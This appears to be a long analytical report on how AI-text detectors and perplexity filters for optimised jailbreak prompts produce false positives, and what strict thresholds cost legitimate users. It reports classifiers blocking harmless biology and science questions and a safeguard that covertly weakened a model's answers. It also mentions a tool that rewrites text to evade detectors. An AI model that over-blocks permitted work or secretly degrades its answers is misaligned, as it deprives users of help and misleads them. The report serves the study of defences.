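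Direct measurements of perplexity only weakly support the vocabulary effect. Liang and colleagues analysed the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before the release of ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after the researchers controlled for the papers' review ratings. But the p-value was 0.035, which with so many papers corresponds to a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation if the groups were of similar size. An author's country is also a poor guide to native language, and co-authors may have corrected many abstracts.

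The edited manuscripts provide a rough estimate of the effect of errors. *Style as a Confound* reports average log-likelihood scores of 0.981 for the originals and 0.985 for the edited versions, which convert back to perplexities of about 21 and 18. These perplexities are approximate because the scores were averaged after conversion, but the difference is in the same direction as in Smirnov's experiment. The editors also changed the wording, so not all of the difference comes from errors.

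This explanation applies to detectors that depend on predictability, but it fails for some trained ones. MAGE and RADAR gave manuscripts lower machine scores after editing, possibly because they had learned in training to associate careful academic English with human authors. The evidence is mixed even for grammar corrections alone. When the researchers sorted a sample of the edits by type, grammar corrections lowered the RoBERTa detector's score by an average of 0.004. The originals already had an average score of 0.92, which left little room for an increase, but a real effect of the size Smirnov measured should not have turned into a decrease.

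### What learner English means for filters against optimised text

A perplexity filter that looks for optimised text flags *high* perplexity, so a limited vocabulary makes a false positive less likely. Errors raise the risk, but it appears to be small for a text of normal length. The non-native manuscripts had a perplexity of roughly 21, whereas the thresholds that Alon and Kamfonas tested against nonsense strings were 400 and 1,000. Educated adults, mostly researchers and applicants, wrote these manuscripts, so they provide little evidence about beginners. But even the invented essay with errors in 15% of its tokens reaches only 49.

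The risk is greater with windowed perplexity. Suppose that most tokens have a surprise of 3 and that the tokeniser splits a misspelled word into three pieces, each with a surprise of 8. In a window of ten tokens, one such word raises the perplexity from 20 to

exp((7 × 3 + 3 × 8) / 10) = exp(4.5) ≈ 90

and two raise it to exp(6.0), or about 400. Over a whole message of 300 tokens, the same two words would raise the perplexity only from 20 to 22. A windowed filter with a strict limit could therefore flag a learner for two bad spellings in the same phrase, while a filter that averages over the message would notice nothing. Short messages carry the same risk.

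Native speakers make typing errors too, and a perplexity filter can't distinguish a slip from a gap in the writer's knowledge of English. Any disadvantage for learners would come from how often they make errors and how unusual those errors are. A learner who spells a word by the rules of another language may produce a string that is rare in the reference model's training data, while "teh" for "the" is common enough on the web that it may raise perplexity only slightly.

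Trained discriminators are harder to predict. A classifier whose natural examples are all tidy English, like the one in Adversarial Suffix Filtering, might associate misspelled words, which split into many tokens, with optimised strings. It might equally rely on stray brackets and code fragments, which learners' messages seldom contain.

None of the studies of learner English above tested a filter for optimised text, and the tests of such filters did not report results for learners separately. A direct test could run a filter on learners' messages and on corrected versions that keep the vocabulary. The difference in how often the filter flagged each set would measure the effect of the errors. Comparing the corrected messages with native speakers' messages on the same tasks would then isolate the effect of vocabulary and sentence structure. The sample would have to include beginners and unedited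 chat messages, because exam essays and academic manuscripts leave out the writers whose errors are most likely to trigger such a filter.

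## Formal, technical and templated text that is too predictable

People who write carefully often choose the expected word. Students follow the conventions they learned, journalists follow a house style, and lawyers reuse clauses that courts have already interpreted. A language model trained on many such texts can predict much of the next one. Detectors that treat predictability as a sign of machine writing therefore flag these texts, even when the author has an excellent command of the language.

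### Formal essays and newspaper articles

In tests by Smirnov, a detector built on the small language model ELECTRA flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and 33.5% of New York Times articles at its default threshold. The median essay got a machine score of 99.5%.

Less predictable machine text often passed as human. Chatbots pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick an unlikely one. The detector had caught 100 machine-written samples, but at a higher temperature, 86 of them passed as human. At normal settings, chatbots usually write more predictably than professionals. When Smirnov compared texts of equal length, between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had lower perplexity than the median professional text.

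The share of essays flagged depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold of the ELECTRA detector | Formal essays flagged |
|---|---|
| Default | 70% |
| Flags 1% of informal human text | 40% |
| Catches 90% of machine text from familiar generators | 5.5% |
| Catches 90% of machine text from unfamiliar generators | 68% |

Another training run gave 8% instead of 5.5%. Text from unfamiliar generators gets lower machine scores, so catching it requires a lower threshold, which most of the essays then exceed too.

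Only some detectors have this problem. Smirnov set eight detectors to flag 5% of informal human text. Four of them flagged between 71% and 98% of the formal essays, but the other four flagged only 2% to 12%.

### Scientific abstracts and literature reviews

At its default threshold, the ELECTRA detector also flagged 65% of a set of scientific texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) cites two earlier studies of academic writing. Dalalah and Dalalah found that literature reviews are especially prone to false positives, presumably because their formulaic style resembles a chatbot's. Rashidi and colleagues found false positive rates of around 8% for manuscripts in some types of medical journal.

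Newer commercial detectors make fewer such errors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, although a true rate of up to about 1% would be compatible with this result. Of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%:

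| Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

The recent flags may not be false positives, because some authors may have used a chatbot. Heavier chatbot use in theology and political science would explain both the recent flags and why neither detector flagged theology abstracts from 2013. Vocabulary explains this less well. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary go with higher machine scores, and numbers and symbols with lower ones, which could make theology look more machine-like than chemistry, whoever wrote it. But theologians used academic vocabulary in 2013 too. The correlations also come from a mixture of original abstracts and chatbot rewrites, so they may partly reflect the chatbot's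 own vocabulary.

### Templates and legal boilerplate

A form letter is usually more predictable than an essay, because thousands of people have sent nearly the same one. Legal language is also predictable. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that the typical token in US laws was 4.5 bits less surprising than in general English. If the average surprise per token fell by the same amount, perplexity would be about 23 times lower.

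Published false positive rates for contracts and form letters are hard to find, but results for scripted dialogue, which is also highly predictable, give some indication. Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 72.3% of scripted dialogue, compared with 4.9% of ordinary human answers that were not in the training data.

Because a standard payment reminder follows a template, its wording is also almost no evidence of who wrote it. A clerk who sends one may have typed only the name and the amount, and a chatbot would produce much the same sentences because it learned from such letters.

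### How instructions change the verdict

Employers and publishers often prescribe the structure, length and tone of a text. For each task, Kirichenko gave models writing in Russian a neutral brief, a brief with strict editorial rules, and a brief that told them to avoid typical features of machine writing. The table shows how the results for the last two briefs differed from those for the neutral one.

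| Measure | Strict editorial rules | Avoid machine features |
|---|---|---|
| Style index (0 to 100) | +3.3 | −1.8 |
| Trained classifier (machine probability, 0 to 1) | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Perplexity under a Russian language model | About +1% (not significant) | About +12% |
| Language model as judge (0 to 100) | +0.5 (not significant) | +0.5 |

Strict rules made the same writer's text score as more machine-like on both the style index and the classifier. The brief to avoid machine features lowered both scores and raised perplexity, but the judge rated these texts as slightly more machine-like. All the effects are small, and the classifier's results cover only one of three genres. The writers were all machines, so the study does not measure how much a strict brief raises the risk of a false positive for a person.

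Kirichenko tested the classifier on 803 human texts from before 2022. Scientific papers were never in its training data, and it flagged a median of 6.6% of them across 18 ways of splitting the data, compared with 3.8% of all human texts. In the worst split, template-based marketing texts were also excluded from training, so the only human examples were free-form prose. The classifier then flagged 52% of the scientific papers and 38% of the template-based texts. This shows that a classifier whose only human training examples are free-form prose can mistake other conventional human writing for machine text.

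Formatting alone can reverse a classifier's verdict. When Kirichenko removed the bold markers from one machine-written text without changing its words, its estimated probability of being machine-written fell from at least 97% to at most 23% in all six applicable versions of the classifier. The software that prepared the texts had treated bold lines as headings, and without the markers it counted them as prose. A company template with bold section titles could therefore change an employee's score.

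These error rates may not carry over to other collections, because the human and machine texts came from different sources. A classifier given only the source name reached a perfect median AUROC of 1.0000, and one given 22 style features reached 0.9973.

### Published text that the model has memorised

Some human writing is predictable to the reference model because the model was trained on it. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book about AI. One detector labelled one of them machine-written with 98.7% confidence, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which could explain the result. If a model has memorised a passage well enough to give each token a probability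 of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

Researchers use the same signal for membership inference, the task of finding out whether a text was in a model's training data. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) describes several methods. The simplest treats low average surprise as evidence that the model was trained on the text. Another compares the surprise with that of a second, similar model. A third divides the surprise by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model was never trained on it.

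Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that the same score is asymptotically the best one for detecting machine text and for membership inference, which means identifying texts a model was trained on. In their experiments, a method designed to detect machine text performed best on both tasks. Improving a detector may therefore do little to stop it from flagging well-known human texts, since a score that recognises machine text well can also recognise memorised text well.

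But memorisation does not mislead every detector. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, although language models were probably trained on many of them. Memorisation also can't explain flags on unpublished work. NPR describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who lost a possible job after several detectors flagged her writing sample, although the client said the results were not decisive. Callison-Burch suggests that stylistic patterns such as em dashes and lists of three can cause such errors.

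### A direction inherited from the pretrained model

A trained detector starts as a pretrained language model, which represents each text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, then teaches it to separate human from machine text. According to Smirnov, fine-tuning mostly amplifies a direction in that space along which the pretrained model already orders texts by typicality.

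Smirnov found one direction in the pretrained model by subtracting the average position of human texts from that of machine texts. Another came from human texts alone and pointed towards those that a reference model found more predictable. The cosine of the angle between the two was about 0.79, where 1 would mean that they were identical. If h(x) is the position of a text and d is the typicality direction, scaled to length 1, the text's typicality is

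s(x) = h(x) · d

and the rest of its representation is h(x) − s(x)d.

A fine-tuned detector can be split into an inherited part, which follows the pretrained model's typicality direction, and a residual, which fine-tuning added. On text from generators absent from training, the inherited part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, about as good as the whole detector's 0.844. The residual reached only 0.55 to 0.60, little better than guessing, though it helps with familiar generators. The inherited part also gives formal human writing a high machine score.

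Two other tests support this account. A simple classifier on the pretrained model, without fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 0.752 on unseen generators, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector. Its advantage over guessing was 76% of the detector's (0.252/0.331). When Smirnov compared human and machine texts that were equally typical inside the model, the AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

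Matching the texts by their perplexity under an outside model lowered the AUROC only to 0.83, so a detector's internal typicality is not the same as perplexity. For New York Times articles, which were familiar from training, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when internal typicality was equal, so the detector had evidently learned more about familiar material than its typicality.

Smirnov found much the same pattern in Chinese and in Python code:

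| AUROC on unseen generators | Inherited part | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.825 | 0.648 |
| Python | 0.994 | 0.73 |

The Chinese detector flagged 14.5% of human-written Wikipedia text and 1.8% of informal text. Average log-perplexities correspond to a perplexity of about 7 for machine text, 16 for Wikipedia and 27 for informal writing. Memorisation may contribute to Wikipedia's lower perplexity, since language models are commonly trained on it. In Python, the detector flagged functions written in the standard idiom about 1.9 to 2.5 times as often as unusual ones of the same length, but only when it was trained on code from the more predictable of two generators.

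Matching texts by typicality had brought the detection of unseen generators close to guessing, but it did not do so in Chinese or Python, because other features also separated human from machine text. A test in French was inconclusive.

### Absolute and normalised scores

Detectors without a trained classifier compute a score directly from a language model's probabilities. An absolute score depends only on how predictable the text is, while a normalised score compares that predictability with the level expected in context. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a normalised score, compares the log-probability of each token with the average for the tokens that the model might have produced in its place. Binoculars also normalises, dividing the log-perplexity of the text by the average cross-entropy between two models' next-token predictions.

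Suppose an academic sentence leaves few sensible word choices, so its expected and actual surprise per token are both 1.5. A chatbot's sentence on a more open topic has an expected surprise of 2.5 but an actual surprise of 1.5, because the chatbot keeps choosing likely words. An absolute score is the same for both sentences. Dividing actual by expected surprise gives 1 for the academic sentence and 0.6 for the chatbot's, so a normalised score can distinguish them.

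Smirnov measured how often each score ranks a random formal human text as more machine-like than a random informal one. A value of 0.5 means that neither type tends to rank higher.

| Score | Type | AUROC, formal against informal human text |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | Absolute | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | Absolute | 0.907 |
| GLTR (based on the model's top guess) | Absolute | 0.870 |
| Binoculars | Normalised | 0.454 |
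| Fast-DetectGPT | Normalised | 0.328 |

The absolute scores all put formal writers at a disadvantage. Of the normalised scores, Binoculars is close to neutral, while Fast-DetectGPT ranks the informal text as more machine-like in about two out of three pairs. Normalising can therefore shift the bias to other writers instead of removing it.

The correction helps formal writers because it partly restores the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which absolute scores ignore. When Smirnov added the correction gradually, the AUROC of formal against informal text fell steadily from 0.78 to 0.51. Using a model of human writing as the denominator also worked. The AUROC for distinguishing machine text from formal student essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907.

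In *Style as a Confound*, the absolute scores flagged nearly all of the academic manuscripts. Among the normalised scores, Binoculars and DetectLLM-LRR flagged almost none, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged about a quarter. A normalised score can therefore still have a high false positive rate if its threshold does not suit the text.

Normalised scores may also catch less machine text. At the same false positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9% of the text from Smirnov's unseen generators, while a trained classifier caught 96.6%. But in the original Binoculars paper, cited by Kirichenko, the method caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The loss in detection therefore depends strongly on the generator.

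### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov calls the main result a "no-go", because no method tested removed the bias against formal writing while preserving the detection of unseen generators. Part of the argument is mathematical. If a detector's score depends only on typicality, then

share of formal texts flagged ≥ share of machine texts caught − δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the two groups, the largest possible difference between their probabilities of falling within any given set of typicality values. If δ is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must flag at least 60% of formal human text. No threshold can avoid this.

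The proof covers only detectors that rely solely on typicality. Smirnov acknowledges that it does not show that every detector that works on new generators must rely solely on typicality. That part of the no-go claim rests on experiments, some of which the table summarises.

| Method (and model) | Formal human texts flagged | Detection of unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract typicality from a finished detector (ELECTRA) | Essays: 5.5% → 4.7% | Almost unchanged |
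| Erase the typicality direction with LEACE, a mathematical procedure (ELECTRA) | Essays: up 10.7 percentage points | Preserved |
| Train for features shared by all generators (ELECTRA) | Essays: 4.6% → 4.0% | Preserved |
| Penalise correlation between score and typicality (RoBERTa) | Essays: 40% → 98% | AUROC 0.89 → 0.04 |
| Adversarial training to hide typicality (ELECTRA) | News articles: 21% → 32% | 0.76 → 0.16 |

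On ELECTRA, two of the methods reduced false positives slightly and preserved detection, but these improvements did not hold elsewhere. On RoBERTa, training for shared features cut detection of unseen machine text from 87% to 10%. Combining eight detectors did not help either, because they share much of the same bias.

Subtracting typicality can still help a particular detector. With the threshold set to flag 1% of New York Times articles, it raised the share of machine text that one deployed detector caught from zero to 90.4%. The detector's ability to separate human text from the text of unseen generators did not change. On text from 2025 commercial models, subtracting typicality lowered the share caught from 81.8% to 74.1%.

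Adding formal texts labelled as human to the training data was the most effective remedy. In one test, this cut the share of student essays flagged from 68% to 42%. With a simple classifier on the pretrained model, a few dozen such texts reduced the bias without weakening detection of unseen generators. Smirnov calls such labelling the only way found around the no-go. However, it never fully closed the gap, and it can move the errors to other writers. Under one aggressive setting, the share of student essays flagged fell to 14%, but the share for learners of English rose to 80%, so a developer would need labelled examples from every group that the detector will judge.

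Smirnov also compared 56 deployed detectors and found a strong trade-off between fairness to formal writers and detection of unseen generators (rank correlation −0.85). No detector did well on both, but Fakespot's detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on unseen generators and missed the fairness cutoff of 0.5 by less than 0.005. The comparison also left out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, which tends to make a trade-off look stronger.

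### Commercial detectors with few false positives

Some detectors rarely flag formal essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. The applications from 2020 to 2022 are a good test of false positives, because ChatGPT came out one day before the last of those deadlines.

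| Essays from 2020 to 2022 | GPTZero (high confidence) | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI-written | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Labelled as AI-written or mixed | 0.6% to 1.0% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

An applicant is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a single essay is. Pangram labeled at least one essay "AI-written" or "mixed" for 11.9% of applicants in 2022. If errors were independent across essays, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵, or about 13%. The errors were therefore not concentrated on a few writers with an especially predictable style. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants.

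A low false positive rate does not by itself contradict the no-go, because a detector can have a low rate simply by missing most machine text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, score-based detectors flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages in Kazakh, but they also missed much of the machine text.

The abstracts tested by Karr and colleagues provide better evidence, because they include both kinds of error. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts for the articles from 2013 to 2015. Pangram missed 2.6% of these and GPTZero 15.7%, and neither flagged any of the originals. High recall and few false positives are thus possible together on formal academic prose. (When Gemini only revised the original abstract, Pangram missed 36% and GPTZero 62%.)

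This result would refute a broad version of the no-go only if Gemini's writing was new to the detectors. The companies can train their detectors on text from new models, along with formal human writing of the kind that helped in Smirnov's tests. The no-go therefore applies to the methods Smirnov tried on unfamiliar generators, not to detectors in general.

### A filter with two limits

A company might want to stop both nonsense strings and machine-written messages by passing only text with a perplexity between 8 and 200. Suppose that a customer pastes a standard letter of 20 tokens. Sixteen are stock phrases with a probability of 0.5 each, and the other four, a name and an order number, have a probability of 0.01 each. The perplexity is

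exp((16 × 0.69 + 4 × 4.61) / 20) ≈ 4.4

and the filter flags the letter as machine-written. Another customer sends a terminal command of 12 tokens. Four are standard symbols and options with a probability of 0.2 each, and eight belong to file names and identifiers, with a probability of 0.0005 each. The perplexity is

exp((4 × 1.61 + 8 × 7.60) / 12) ≈ 270

and the filter flags the command as a possible attack. Both messages are legitimate, but one is too predictable and the other not predictable enough.

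If one customer sends the letter and the command together, the average surprise over all 32 tokens is about 3.0, which gives a perplexity of about 21. The message passes, although the filter would block either part alone. A windowed version with the same limits could still flag both parts.

Raising the upper limit to 500 would let the command through with little loss of detection, since nearly 90% of the optimised prompts that Alon and Kamfonas tested had a perplexity above 1,000. The lower limit is harder to relax, because it would have to fall to about 4 to pass the letter, and the filter would then also pass machine text with a perplexity of 7, the average in Smirnov's Chinese test.

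## What a strict threshold costs legitimate users

A strict threshold catches more attacks than a lenient one but also stops more legitimate messages. If attacks are rare, nearly every flag is wrong even at a false positive rate of 1%. Some people are wrongly flagged far more often than others, and a wrong flag can mean a few seconds' delay or the loss of a job.

### Rare attacks, many false alarms

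Suppose that a chatbot receives one million prompts a day, 100 of them optimised, and that its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 95 attacks and flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 legitimate prompts. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

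In this example, only 0.94% of flags are correct, or about one in 106. Catching every attack would add only five correct flags, so better recall would hardly change that share. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one legitimate prompt in 10,500. Jain and colleagues measured a false positive rate of nearly 9% for their windowed filter on AlpacaEval, which would produce almost 90,000 false alarms a day in this example.

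Security teams monitoring company networks for break-ins have the same problem. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Axelsson described it two decades ago as the base-rate fallacy, in which even a very accurate classifier produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. The survey also cites recent measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

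### Who gets the false alarms

The overall false positive rate can be 1% even when the rate for a small group is much higher. Suppose 3% of legitimate prompts come from people who often paste terminal commands, and the filter flags 20% of their prompts but only 0.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.4%, or just under 1%.

| Senders | Share of prompts | False positive rate | False alarms per day | For a person sending 50 prompts a day |
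|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 3% | 20% | About 6,000 | Ten a day |
| Everyone else | 97% | 0.4% | About 3,900 | One every five days |

The group sends 3% of the prompts and gets about 60% of the false alarms. A company could easily miss this in testing. In a random sample of 1,000 legitimate prompts, the filter would flag about ten, and six of those would come from the group. Unless the testers know who sent each prompt, they see only the overall false alarm rate of 1%.

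Tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 provide an example from a different kind of filter. The model has classifiers that look for dangerous topics, and a blocked request can go to a weaker model instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted blocked requests as failures instead of using the weaker model's answers, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers had therefore blocked at least 37.6% of these questions, all of them harmless test items.

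The errors also persist from day to day because people send similar material repeatedly. Flags are therefore not independent, but if they were, someone in the affected group who sends 50 prompts in a day would have about one chance in 70,000 of avoiding a flag (0.8⁵⁰), compared with 82% for other people. A perplexity filter also gives the same text the same score every time, so resending it does not help. The user has to change the text, which may be possible for a question but defeats the purpose of sending an error log.

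### What a lower false positive rate costs in detection

For some filters, a threshold lenient enough to clear legitimate text misses nearly all machine-generated text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested an AI-text detector that flagged 76.3% of human-written arXiv abstracts at its default threshold of 0.5. When the threshold was raised to 0.9999, the detector flagged none of the abstracts, but the share of machine text it caught fell from 98.5% to 1.2%. They found no single threshold that worked well.

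Other detectors separate the two kinds of text much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open one based on RoBERTa on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching texts by four language models. The human passages were news articles, blog posts, product and restaurant reviews, novel excerpts and résumés. For each detector, they capped the false positive rate, chose a threshold that met the cap, and measured how much machine text the detector then missed. The table gives the results for text by Claude Opus 4, on which the commercial detectors generally did worst.

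| Cap on false positives | Missed by Pangram | Missed by OriginalityAI | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0% | 2.9% | 92.8% |

The jump in GPTZero's miss rate from 2.9% to 100% probably comes from the way it reports scores. It flagged the same 0.71% of human passages, about 14 texts, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that these texts scored at or near the maximum. Keeping the false positive rate below 0.71% would then require a threshold that no text can reach, so the detector would catch nothing. With finer scores, GPTZero might have missed far less machine-generated text.

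Under a cap of 0.5%, OriginalityAI still caught 77% of the text by Claude Opus 4 and 99% of the text by Gemini 2.0 Flash in this audit, so Kirichenko's summary that only one commercial system still worked is too harsh. Pangram was the only commercial system that lost almost nothing.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is also too low for a sample of this size, since a single passage is 0.05% of it. The false positive rate also varied by type of text. With thresholds chosen separately for each type, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of the human-written product reviews and none of the résumés.

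People can also disguise machine-written text, so that a school or publisher catches less of it at the same false positive rate. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the model and the type of text. Pangram missed at most 5%. If such programs can fool a detector, a larger share of the people it flags will have used a chatbot openly or not at all.

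### Refusals

When a chatbot refuses a prompt, the user gets no answer and may stop using the product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from public chat logs by comparing what users did after a chatbot refused a prompt with what they did after the same chatbot answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points.

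The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, many users tried again after a refusal. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty, which makes the chatbot produce a new answer, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request.

Kireyev studied refusals by the chatbot itself, on prompts with at least a slight sign of harmful content, and many of the users were enthusiasts and testers. Someone whose part number triggers a filter might be more puzzled than discouraged. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines refusals in chats about mental health. Some users came to accept the refusal, while others gave up on the system, including one who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini.

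In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses from an AI system. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were infrequent and made no difference when they were frequent. The explanations cited missing or conflicting information, so the result may not carry over to security filters. If it does, a better error message would help the person flagged once every five days more than the person flagged ten times a day.

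False positives can draw public complaints. In July 2026, Fable 5 users posted screenshots of flags on school-level biology questions, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions (NDTV Profit, *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*, 2026). According to the notice they received, the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe, routine work.

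### Silent changes

Silent responses avoid this annoyance, but they leave people with worse results and no reason to look for the cause. Adversarial Suffix Filtering, for example, deletes suspicious passages without telling the user. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about advanced AI development, also without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

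Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 prompts in a million. The backlash began within hours, and the company soon apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. The low rate did little to reassure researchers, because anyone who got a disappointing answer couldn't tell whether their prompt was among those affected. However, some of the anger was about the policy itself and would probably have arisen even if the model had refused openly.

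One argument for keeping flags secret is that an attacker who sees a flag knows the last attempt failed, and can use a program to vary the text until the flag disappears. But legitimate users can use the same information to correct a mistake, and a filter can't show it to them without also showing it to attackers.

### Delays and identity checks

A delay is usually the mildest consequence if the user eventually gets the full answer. An OpenAI help page describes additional safety checks that requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger for some GPT-5.6 models. The user can wait for the check to finish or retry with a faster but less capable model. If the system then withholds the answer, the page recommends a narrower request with only the necessary context.

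Many flags in a short time can lead to checks on every request from the account, including requests on unrelated subjects. New flags can extend this period. If a naturalness filter followed the same rule, someone in the affected group would have to wait for checks on all 50 of their daily prompts instead of ten. At 20 seconds per check, that is about 17 minutes a day instead of three, and the checks might never stop, because the same kind of text would keep triggering them. A user who thinks the system is wrong can contact support, but few people would do so ten times a day, since each report needs details such as the exact message, the model and the time.

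Some companies also ask flagged users to prove who they are. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent high-risk requests for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to a less capable one, and that affected users could regain access by joining a programme that verifies their identity. One check can prevent many later errors, which suits a security professional with a steady job but works less well for people who have no accepted documents or don't want their name linked to their questions. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not be right for everyone and planned to apply most checks to individual requests instead of whole accounts.

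### Accusations

When a flag leads to an accusation, the harm can last long after the text stops mattering. Kirichenko points out that missing a machine-written text usually does little harm, while an accused author may find it nearly impossible to prove they wrote it.

NPR reported in October 2026 that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, believes she lost a job because of flags on her writing sample. McGraw told the client that she had written the sample herself, but didn't press the matter because the job was minor. She was paid for the sample, and the client cites experience and fit as the reasons for choosing another writer.

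Whether or not the flags contributed to that decision, they changed how McGraw writes. She now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. These changes make her work worse by her own standards, but a detector's false positive rate would not reflect them.

Machine-written submissions also burden editors. Neil Clarke, who runs the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that monthly submissions rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to twice that by early 2023, when he temporarily stopped accepting them. He estimates that machine-written submissions have increased his workload by about 30%. Clarke does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help editors who check the results. He would have editors reject a suspicious story without accusing its author. This protects the author's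 reputation, but the author never learns of the suspicion and so can't answer it.

The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sees serious harm from both kinds of error. An author whose work is wrongly flagged can lose a contract and their reputation, and publishers can lose readers' trust when machine-written work goes undetected.

### Reviewers who stop looking

A company can have people review flags before anything happens to the user. In the example with one million prompts, reviewers would have about 10,100 flags to read a day. At one minute per flag, that takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and each person would find four or five attacks a day.

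People review alarms poorly when nearly all of them are false. According to figures cited in *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical company's security centre receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, far more than its analysts can investigate, and over half are false.

Experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, suggests that attention also fades within a single session. The assistant can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Better evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands, reported by the website Hyrax. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%.

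Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used its data to justify making automatic approval the default. The data also came from programmers approving their own assistant's commands, not from professional reviewers. But if reviewers recognised only 5% of the attacks they saw, about 90 of the 95 that the filter had caught would still get through. A strict threshold can then reduce security, because the extra false alarms tire the people who check the real ones.

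### When a strict threshold is worth it

A strict threshold may still be justified if a single missed attack could empty a bank account or help someone build a weapon, even if it delays thousands of messages. Anthropic made this argument when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would also have affected people with no interest in biology.

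In Anthropic's tests, a later version of the classifier blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. By the company's later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Whether they were justified depends on how much misuse the broad version prevented, and the announcement gives no figure for that.

The trade-off is easier to judge with a cost for each kind of error. Let M be the cost of a missed attack and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per prompt is

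cost = π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FA

A stricter setting is worthwhile if M/A is greater than the number of extra false alarms per extra attack caught. The table applies this to three invented settings for the chatbot with one million prompts a day.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Better than the row above if a missed attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
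| No filter | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 false alarms |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 600 false alarms |
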